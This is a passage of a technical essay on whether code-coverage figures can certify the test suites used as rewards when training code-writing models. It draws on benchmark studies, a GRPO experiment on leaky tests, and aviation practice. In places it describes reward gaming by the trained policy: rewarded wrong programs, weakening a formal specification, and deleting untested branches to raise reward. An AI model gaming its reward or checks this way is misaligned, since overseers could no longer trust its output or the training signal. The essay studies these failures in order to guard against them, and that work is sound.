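def delivery_fee(weight, member):
    fee = 5
    if weight >= 10:
        fee = 12
    if weight > 20:        # not in the task
        fee = 20
    if member:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The generated program with the surcharge also passes, since neither test uses a parcel over 20 kg. The tests still cover 100% of the reference, but they cover only 7/8 of the statements and 5/6 of the branch outcomes in the generated program, and the report marks the surcharge as unrun. Measuring coverage on generated programs can therefore reveal logic that a program added, but it cannot show that required logic is missing.

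Unrun code doesn't prove that a generated program is wrong, though. This version is correct for every parcel:

```
def delivery_fee(weight, member):
    if member:
        return 0
    if weight >= 10:
        return 12
    return 5
```

Neither test reaches its last line, because the only light parcel belongs to a member. All four programs pass the suite:

| Program | Statement coverage of that program | Branch coverage of that program | Who pays the wrong fee |
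|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 6/6 | 4/4 | Nobody |
| No weight rule | 3/3 | 2/2 | Non-members with parcels under 10 kg |
| Added surcharge | 7/8 | 5/6 | Non-members with parcels over 20 kg |
| Correct, with early returns | 4/5 | 3/4 | Nobody |

A trainer that deducted reward for unrun code would penalize the correct program with early returns but not the program without a weight rule.

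The unrun line in the correct program still shows the suite's maintainers that they need a test with a light parcel for a non-member. The program without a weight rule fails that test. Measuring coverage over many generated programs for the same task can therefore expose logic missing from one program, but only if at least one other program contains that logic.

Coverage of the reference also depends on how its author wrote it. The whole fee function fits on one line:

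```
return 0 if member else 12 if weight >= 10 else 5
```

A single test now reaches 100% statement coverage. If that test uses a member's parcel, a program that always returns 0 will pass. Branch coverage would still require more tests if the tool measures decisions within a line, but not if it records only jumps between lines.

### Tests that cover short reference solutions

Many coding benchmarks have reference solutions almost as short as the fee function. OpenAI's HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python tasks, whose reference solutions average 6.30 statements and 4.42 branches. In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had five language models write up to 500 tests per task and measured how much of these solutions the tests covered. Tests from four models covered at least 94% of the statements and 96% of the branches. Tests from the fifth, CodeGen, covered about 78% of each, but it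 produced only 56 usable tests per task on average, compared with 382 to 411 for the others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the high coverage may come from the short solutions and the large number of tests.

Their method, CodeT, uses the tests to choose among 100 programs that a model wrote for the same task, so these tests judge programs other than the reference, just as a reward suite does. CodeT puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group, then prefers groups with many programs and many passed tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking the groups by passed tests alone. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models, each of which wrote both the programs and the tests:

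| Model | Statement coverage of the reference | Tasks solved without selection | Tasks solved by passed tests alone | Tasks solved with CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 95.3% | 33.5% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| code-davinci-001 | 94.9% | 39.0% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | 95.7% | 47.0% | 58.4% | 65.8% |

The three sets of tests differ by less than one percentage point in statement coverage, yet choosing programs by passed tests alone did worse than no selection for two of the models and much better for the third. The models' programs differ as well as their tests, so the table does not isolate the effect of test quality. A separate comparison does, because it uses the same programs throughout, all from a model called InCoder. When CodeT chose among them using InCoder's own tests, which covered 94.0% of the statements, it solved 20.6% of the tasks. With tests from code-davinci-002,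 it solved 26.8%.

One task shows how tests can favour a wrong program. The task is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Some generated programs accepted numbers equal to the threshold, a boundary mistake like the one in the fee function. These programs passed 226 of the generated tests, while the correct ones passed 218. At least eight of the tests must therefore have been wrong. CodeT still chose a correct program, because 61 programs shared the correct behaviour and 30 shared the wrong one.

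HumanEval's own tests had a different weakness: there were too few of them. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025) gives an average of 7.7 tests per task, and about 80 times as many in the extended version, HumanEval+. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, the framework that produced the extra tests. EvalPlus generates new inputs with a language model and by changing existing ones. The new tests rejected a significant amount of code that HumanEval had accepted, so the measured pass rates had been too high.

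EvalPlus also produced a version of HumanEval+ that has 47 times fewer tests but is similarly effective. This version has less than twice as many tests as the original HumanEval, so most of the improvement must have come from better inputs rather than more of them.

### Rebuilding whole programs

With larger programs, the reference and the generated program can differ much more. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), models receive a compiled program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks come from open-source projects such as the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. A language-model agent with access to the original source code wrote the tests, measuring line coverage as it worked and adding tests for code it had missed. The tests check only what a user could observe, such as printed output or new files, so a program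 in any language can pass.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues compared these suites with the projects' own tests, measuring the coverage of both on the original programs. Across 100 projects, the generated suites covered 79.7% of the lines on average and the projects' own suites covered 56.8%. Twelve of the projects had a dedicated suite for the behaviour of the whole program, which allows a stricter comparison. For these twelve, the reported averages are 62.16% for the generated suites and 66.11% for the projects' own. (The twelve separate figures for the generated suites average 64.5%, so there is a small error somewhere, but the average for the projects' own suites is higher either way.) The generated suites had higher coverage in six of the twelve projects and were more than 10 percentage points lower in four.

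For Doxygen, a documentation tool, the generated suite covered 13% of the lines. A model could leave out whatever the other 87% of the code does without failing any tests. Even high coverage of the original would give little assurance about the generated programs, because they differ so much from it. In half of the 1,800 runs, the model used a different language from the original. Among the solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Some of these programs may be more compact, while others may lack features.

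None of the nine models passed every test for any task, so the results don't show how often wrong programs pass a whole suite. Yang, Lieret and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass and still behave differently on inputs the tests don't use.

They also used an automatic check to flag tests with weak assertions, which looked only at whether the program exited normally or searched the output for a very short string. The agent then revised these tests. To measure the check's effect, the researchers ran the tests on a trivially wrong dummy program, which passed 18.5% of the tests written without the check and 3.7% of those written with it. They discarded any test that the dummy still passed.

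This removes tests that accept almost any program, but a dummy program is much easier to reject than one with a plausible mistake. Both tests of the fee function would reject a program that always returns nothing, but they accept the program without a weight rule.

### Coverage measured on the generated programs

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) measured coverage directly on generated programs. Four models each wrote ten programs per task for LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming-contest tasks. The researchers ran all ten programs on the same ten inputs, which they made by altering the benchmark's test inputs.

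| Model | Tasks solved at the first attempt | Line coverage of its programs | Branch coverage of its programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.8% | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.2% | 93.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.5% | 91.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 91.7% | 87.9% |

The share of tasks solved ranges from under a third to over four fifths across models, but coverage varies by no more than two percentage points. Line coverage is slightly higher for the two models that solved the fewest tasks. A wrong program can be as easy to cover as a correct one, and an oversimplified program can be easier.

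On average, the inputs left about one in eight branch outcomes untaken. Some of these branches may contain added logic, like the surcharge, but others may handle legitimate cases that the ten inputs didn't include. Between 20% and 27% of the runs crashed, which also lowers coverage because a crashed program doesn't run its remaining lines. He and colleagues did not report coverage separately for correct and wrong programs, so the comparison between models is only indirect evidence about individual programs.

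He and colleagues learned much more from the same ten inputs by comparing the programs' outputs. They scored each task by how far the other programs' outputs differed from those of the model's first program. In a randomly chosen pair of one task that the first program solved and one that it failed, the failed task had the higher score 81% to 84% of the time, depending on the model.

However, programs that produce the same outputs can still be wrong. In one task about pouring water between a glass and a mug, all ten programs were wrong, and eight of them behaved identically on the test inputs. Two wrong programs can agree on every input tested and differ on others, as He and colleagues note.

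### Scoring tests by the wrong programs they expose

Running a test suite on wrong programs is a more direct way to assess how well it will judge other programs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, TestCase-Eval, with 500 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and 200 wrong submissions by human contestants for each problem. A suite's score is the share of those submissions that fail at least one of its tests.

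They did not use line or branch coverage because, they argue, running every line is a poor test of an algorithm, a fully covered program can still be wrong or too slow, and contest solutions have to handle many unusual inputs. They add that coverage no longer separates the models well, since even a model with 6.7 billion parameters exceeded 90% on TESTEVAL.

The fee function shows what the new score adds. Suppose the collection of wrong programs contains the one without a weight rule, the one with a surcharge, and the original faulty function with "over 10". The two-test suite covers the reference fully but exposes none of the three. Each of these extra tests for a non-member exposes exactly one:

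| Extra parcel | Correct fee | Program it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 5 | No weight rule, which returns 12 |
| 10 kg | 12 | Original fault, which returns 5 |
| 25 kg | 12 | Added surcharge, which returns 20 |

The score rises from 0/3 to 3/3, and coverage of the reference stays at 100% throughout.

On TestCase-Eval, the best model, Qwen3-32B, exposed 50.8% of the wrong submissions with one test per problem. With 20 tests, it exposed 95.7% and GPT-4.1 exposed 80.0%. It was harder for the models to read one wrong program and write a single input on which it fails. Qwen3-32B again did best, succeeding 43.8% of the time. Two experienced contestants averaged 93.3% on this task, though they attempted only 20 of the problems.

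The models were especially bad at exposing programs that were too slow. Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers, but only 21.2% of those that exceeded the time limit. This is partly because the models were asked for small inputs, and a slow program often exceeds the limit only on a large one.

These scores measure how well the models chose inputs, not how well they could predict correct results. The models wrote no expected outputs, and the researchers kept only problems for which ten correct submissions gave identical results. The scores also depend on which wrong programs are in the collection. Human contestants wrote those programs in 2024, and a model in training may make different mistakes.

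### Coverage of the task description

Collecting wrong programs takes work, but the task description is available before anyone writes a program. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much of that description a suite tests. Its example is a HumanEval task to average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary, or return −1 if n is greater than m. If a faulty program omits the last rule, one ordinary test still runs every statement in it. Adding a test with n = 7 and m = 5 therefore doesn't increase statement coverage, even though it exposes the fault.

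Prompt coverage treats each requirement in the description as a test goal. A language model estimates which tests meet which goals:

1. A parser splits the description into separate requirements, leaving out code and example tests.
2. The language model reads the description and one test, and judges whether the test is consistent with the description. The tool records the model's surprise at the answer "yes", H = −log P(yes), where P(yes) is the probability the model gives to that answer.
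3. The tool repeats the calculation while steering the model's attention towards one requirement. Attention is the set of weights that control how much each part of the text influences the model's processing. If the requirement's share of the total weight is below a target of 10%, the tool raises it.
4. The test covers the requirement if steering lowers the surprise by enough:

H(with steering) − H(without steering) < τ

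The threshold τ is zero or negative. Suppose steering raises P(yes) from 0.6 to 0.8. With natural logarithms, the surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.22, a change of −0.29, so the test covers the requirement if τ is −0.1. Steering also causes small random changes, so Tambon and colleagues chose τ by trying values on a few examples. Prompt coverage is the fraction of requirements that at least one test covers.

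The description of the fee function might be "Delivery costs 5. Parcels of 10 kg or more cost 12. Members pay nothing." If the method works as intended, the original two tests cover the second and third sentences but not the first. Covering the first requires a test with a light parcel for a non-member, and the program without a weight rule fails that test. But the 12 kg test already covers the second sentence, so the method doesn't require a test with a parcel of exactly 10 kg.

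#### Prompt coverage against suite size

Tambon and colleagues tested the measure on HumanEval+ and 112 LiveCodeBench tasks, using ten generated programs per task. The models Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma3 calculated prompt coverage. A regression estimated how prompt coverage and suite size affect the odds that a suite detects a wrong program. The odds are the probability of detecting the fault divided by the probability of missing it, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change.

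The first two columns of odds ratios below are published values. The third is derived from the published coefficients and applies to suites of three tests.

| Tasks and model | Odds ratio, prompt coverage from 0 to 1 | Odds ratio, one more test | Odds ratio, prompt coverage from 0 to 1 with three tests | Gain in detection with three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.73 | 1.72 | 5.3 | 39 points |
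| HumanEval+, Gemma3 | 3.27 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 15 points |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder | 4.04 | 1.59 | 2.4 | 7 points |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemma3 | 4.34 | 1.49 | 2.9 | 9 points |

The published ratios for prompt coverage and suite size are not comparable, because the first describes a change from no prompt coverage to full coverage and the second a single extra test. Tambon and colleagues nevertheless conclude from them that prompt coverage matters more than suite size. By the same equation, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage multiplies the odds by 12.73, while adding five tests at zero prompt coverage multiplies them by about 15.

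The figure of 12.73 also applies to a suite with no tests, because in the equation the effect of prompt coverage shrinks as the suite grows. The effect falls to 5.3 with three tests and disappears at about nine. The results still support a benefit from prompt coverage in small suites of equal size, which is more than many of the experiments on code coverage found.

#### Using the gaps to write new tests

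In a second experiment, Tambon and colleagues took 156 wrong programs that a random selection of tests had missed and used GPT-4.1-nano to write more tests. The prompt contained either the wrong program with its unrun lines marked or the task description with the uncovered requirements marked.

| Tasks | Guidance | Programs with at least one test that triggers the fault | Programs with at least one test that detects it |
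|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88) | Code coverage | 54 (61.4%) | 16 (18.2%) |
| HumanEval+ (88) | Prompt coverage | 81 (92.0%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench (68) | Code coverage | 35 (51.5%) | 16 (23.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench (68) | Prompt coverage | 52 (76.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and a correct one behave differently on the test's input. It detects the fault if it also passes on the correct program and fails on the faulty one. Tests generated with guidance from code coverage often had an input that triggered the fault but an expected result unsuitable for detecting it. On HumanEval+, these tests triggered 54 faults but detected only 16.

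The difference in detection is large, but it may not come entirely from the coverage measure. Huang and colleagues had found that models write worse tests when they see faulty code, and only the code-coverage condition was built around the faulty program. A third condition, with the task description and no marks, would have shown how much the marked requirements contribute. Code coverage still led to the detection of nine faults that prompt coverage missed.

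Prompt coverage also requires access to a model's attention weights and output probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. Tambon and colleagues caution that attention may not reflect how a model reasons, and their evidence comes from short Python tasks. The relationship with code coverage was weaker on LiveCodeBench, where the requirements are often embedded in a story and harder to match with tests. Prompt coverage is also limited to requirements stated in the description, so if the shop's description leaves out the rule against parcels over 30 kg, the tool cannot mark that rule as uncovered.

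## What a coverage figure can certify about a reward suite

A certificate for a reward suite would have to put an upper limit on the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass every test. The limit would have to hold for the programs the policy will write during training, because those are the ones the suite scores.

Even a low false-accept rate can spoil the reward if most programs are wrong. Suppose 5% of generated programs are correct and always pass, and 2% of the wrong ones also pass. Of 1,000 programs, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong, and 19 of the wrong ones pass. The suite then rewards 69 programs, of which only 50 (72.5%) are correct. If q is the share of programs that are correct and f is the false-accept rate, the share of rewarded programs that are correct is

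q / (q + (1 − q) × f)

| Correct programs | f = 0.5% | f = 2% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.3% | 72.5% | 34.5% |
| 20% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 71.4% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.9% |

Coverage puts no limit on f. The fee function's original two tests cover every statement and branch of the reference solution. If a policy's only wrong program omits the weight rule and charges every non-member 12, both tests accept it and the false-accept rate is 100%. If its only wrong program always returns 5, it fails both tests, which expect 12 and 0, and the rate is 0%. The suite's coverage is the same in both cases, so it can't give an upper limit below 100%. Measuring coverage of the generated programs doesn't help either, since the tests also run every line of the program without a weight rule.

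*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public collections of training tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The share of tasks with a known leak does not give the rate at which wrong solutions are rewarded either, because that rate depends on how often the policy writes the wrong solutions that the tasks accept.

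### Why training can raise the false-accept rate

A suite that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time. Zhang contrasts this with the errors in most studies of unreliable rewards, where verdicts flip at random and the mistakes average out. In one of those studies, Plesner and colleagues found that random error rates of up to 15% did little harm to training.

If each wrong program had a random 2% chance of passing each time it was tested, training would strongly favour correct programs, because they would always receive the reward. If the suite instead always passes the same 2% of wrong programs, those programs receive as much reward as correct ones.

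In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes a group of programs for one task. Each program's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one program in a group of eight passes the tests, it scores +2.65 and the other seven score −0.38, whether or not the passing program is correct.

As a simple model of one task, suppose training makes every passing program more frequent by the same factor, relative to the failing ones:

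| Factor | Correct | Wrong but passing | Wrong and failing | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 5.0% | 1.9% | 93.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 30.8% | 11.7% | 57.4% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 63.8% | 24.3% | 11.9% | 67.1% |
| No failing programs left | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 100% |

The share of rewarded programs that are correct stays at 72.5% throughout, and the suite's coverage of the reference doesn't change. The false-accept rate rises because training removes the wrong programs that fail the suite and keeps those that pass.

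### Training on the original MBPP tests and on stronger ones

Zhang measured how much harm such errors do in practice, and registered the design and main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code-writing model, on 250 tasks from MBPP. One condition based the reward on the original tests, about three per task, and the other replaced them with the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both conditions had five runs of 400 steps, with the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation.

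On 292 tasks kept out of training, the models trained on the extra tests had a pass rate only 0.20 percentage points higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The original tests did inflate the training reward by 8.37 points.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others failed for another reason, such as a faulty extra test that rejected correct code.

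A check that took little compute helped predict, before training, which tasks would produce these programs. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and looked for any that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On tasks this check marked as leaky, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. Nor did it grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although a modest rise could have gone unnoticed for one of them. This fits the simple model above, in which the share of rewarded programs that are wrong stays constant even as rewarded programs become more frequent. It suggests that training did not favour false accepts over correct programs, but it does not show that the false-accept rate stayed the same.

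The experiment gives a reason not to assume that leaky tests always damage what a model learns. Zhang limits the conclusion to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs. The experiment did not measure the coverage of the two sets of tests it compared, so it cannot show whether a coverage figure would have predicted the leaks.

### How aviation uses coverage

Coverage has a narrower role in aviation, one that is easier to defend. Developers follow DO-178C to get airborne software approved. The standard appeared in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013 (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*). Developers first derive tests from the software's requirements, then use structural coverage analysis to find code "not exercised by the requirements-based test procedures" (DO-178C, quoted in Holloway, *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*).

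The analysis therefore checks the requirements-based tests, and developers need no more tests if those already reach the necessary coverage. The necessary coverage depends on the software's level, which reflects how serious a failure would be. Level D requires no structural coverage, Level C requires statement coverage, Level B requires decision coverage, and Level A requires MC/DC.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why the previous edition, DO-178B, required both steps. Tests based on requirements can show that the program does what it should, but they may never run code that has no matching requirement, and such code could do something unintended and unsafe. The tutorial also quotes official guidance under which "exercised" means more than "executed", because someone must have compared the code's behaviour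 with its requirement; a coverage tool cannot establish that anyone did.

Code that the tests did not run needs investigation. NASA's *SWE-189* attributes structural coverage below 100% to one of four causes, including a missing requirement. Each cause requires action from the project manager.

Someone building a reward suite could work in the same order. Tests based on the three stated rules of the fee function might use 3 kg and 10 kg parcels for a non-member and a 3 kg parcel for a member. The program without a weight rule and the one with the original faulty comparison both fail these tests. The program with a surcharge above 20 kg passes, but its coverage report shows that the surcharge code never ran, and none of the rules mentions a surcharge.

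The comparison with aviation is limited because aircraft developers measure coverage on the program that will fly, whereas coverage of a reference solution is measured on a different program from the ones scored in training. Holloway also points out that DO-178C assumes an earlier safety process has supplied all the necessary requirements. Tests based on a task description miss any requirement that the description leaves out.

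### Bounds from a sample of wrong programs

Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that software cannot be assessed with the statistical methods manufacturers typically use to check physical products. Statistics suit a reward suite better, because a policy writes programs at random and a sample of them can represent the rest.

Suppose a trainer samples n wrong programs from the policy and the suite rejects them all. If the true false-accept rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

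f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a suite rejects every program in a sample of n wrong ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-accept rate is close to 3/n. For 300 wrong programs, the bound is 0.99%. If 5% of all programs are correct and always pass, about 84% of rewarded programs would be correct at that false-accept rate. To raise that share to 95%, the trainer would need to test about 1,080 wrong programs and find no false accepts.

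The bound requires independent draws from the policy. Three hundred copies of the same mistake, chosen because they were easy to collect, would provide little evidence about other mistakes. The bound also applies to the average over the sampled tasks, so the rate on one task may be much higher. In a related example from Zhang, only four programs passed one task's original tests, and all four also passed the extra tests. The true share of passing programs that would fail the extra tests could still be as high as 60%.

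The trainer also needs a reliable way to identify wrong programs independently of the suite. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight showed in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (1992) that, without very strong assumptions about error detection, testers cannot always reach the confidence they want in a bound on a program's failure probability. A check that lacked the 30 kg rule would label programs that ignore the rule as correct, so those programs would never enter the sample, however large it was.

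### Estimating failure after tests that all pass

Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, estimate how likely one program is to fail after it has passed all its random tests. Their formulas combine the test results with the distribution of inputs and a prior, which expresses what the tester believed about the failure probability before testing. A common choice of prior is the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/(a + b). After n tests with no failure, the estimated failure probability is

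a / (a + b + n)

Setting a and b to 1 treats every failure probability as equally likely before testing. The estimated failure probability is then 1/5, or 20%, after three passed tests, and 1/107, or 0.9%, after 105. Zhang's two conditions have roughly three and 105 tests per MBPP task. However, the estimates assume that the tests are drawn at random from the inputs the program will receive in use, and that the program wasn't chosen for passing them. Training on a fixed suite violates the second assumption because it selects for programs that pass those tests.

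Miller and colleagues can also adjust their estimate when the distribution of inputs changes. A trainer could apply the same idea to kinds of mistake. Suppose a sample of 300 wrong programs contains 270 with boundary mistakes and 30 with missing rules, and the suite rejects them all. With the same prior for each kind, the estimated false-accept rates are 1/272 and 1/32, and their frequency-weighted average is 0.6%. If a later policy makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the average rises to 1.7%. For a kind of mistake that the sample does not contain, the trainer's estimate comes only from the prior.

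### Behaviour that has not yet appeared

The Good–Turing estimator measures how much a sample is likely to have missed. Böhme applied it to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), which treats each distinct behaviour of a program, such as a path through the code, as a species. The probability U that the next input shows a new species is approximately

U = species seen exactly once / number of inputs

If a fuzzer has run 10,000 inputs and 50 paths have appeared exactly once, U is about 0.5%. The complement, 1 − U, is called sample coverage. It estimates how much of the behaviour the fuzzer would produce, weighted by frequency, has already appeared, whereas code coverage counts parts of the program. Simpler estimates based on the fuzzer's most recent discoveries proved unreliable.

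Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using this estimate to measure residual risk in security certificates. It would give the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, provided the attacker has no more resources than the assessor and no more efficient fuzzer. The certificate would have to state those conditions.

For generated programs, a species could be a pattern of outputs on a fixed set of inputs. If 1,000 programs for a task include 40 patterns that appear exactly once, the next program has about a 4% chance of showing a new pattern. In the worst case, every program with a new pattern is a false accept, and unseen behaviour adds about 4 percentage points to the share of all programs that are false accepts.

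The result depends on what counts as the same behaviour. In the largest persistent group of false accepts that Zhang examined, all 55 confirmed wrong programs had different code. U is 55/55, or 100%, if each distinct piece of code counts as a species, but it could be close to zero if programs with the same wrong output count as one species.

### When the policy changes

All these estimates describe only the policy that produced the sample. In the simple model of training above, a sample taken at the start would give a false-accept rate of about 2%, but the rate rises to 16.9% once passing programs have become ten times as frequent relative to failing ones. The trainer would have to take new samples throughout training to keep a certificate valid.

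Some methods already update tests in response to a model's mistakes. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write tests that expose wrong programs from its own most recent training steps. They use the new tests to choose between finished programs, but still use the original tests to compute the reward for writing programs.

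In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) strengthened the reward suite. For each problem, they collected 64 programs from eight models and wrote new tests over three rounds, aiming at mistakes the existing tests had missed. The average pass rate fell from 43.80% to 31.22%. Some of the drop may come from wrong tests or changes in the set of problems, but it suggests that the earlier suites accepted many wrong programs. The 64 programs stayed the same in every round, so a policy trained on the finished suite could still make mistakes that none of them contained.

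Formal verification avoids the need to sample programs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on a verifier that checks whether a program meets a formal specification for every input. A proof applies to one program, so it stays valid when the policy changes. But it guarantees only what the specification states, and a policy could earn reward by weakening the specification or by assuming what it had to prove. Ma and colleagues check for both and score such programs below partial proofs that do neither.

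Where tests are the only check, the trainer can record coverage on the generated programs during training to help detect when an old sample no longer represents the policy. For each rewarded program, the trainer would record which branches the tests did not take. If the share of untaken branches grew, the policy would be writing more code that the tests do not reach, such as the surcharge. The trainer could then sample new programs for the affected tasks and check them independently. In Zhang's experiment, running the extra tests on programs from training exposed leaks in 74 tasks that had been marked as clean before training.

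Stable coverage would not show that the reward suite is still adequate, since a program that leaves out a required rule can have full coverage. The trainer should also keep coverage out of the reward, because the policy could otherwise raise its reward by deleting every branch that the tests do not take, including those that handle legitimate cases.
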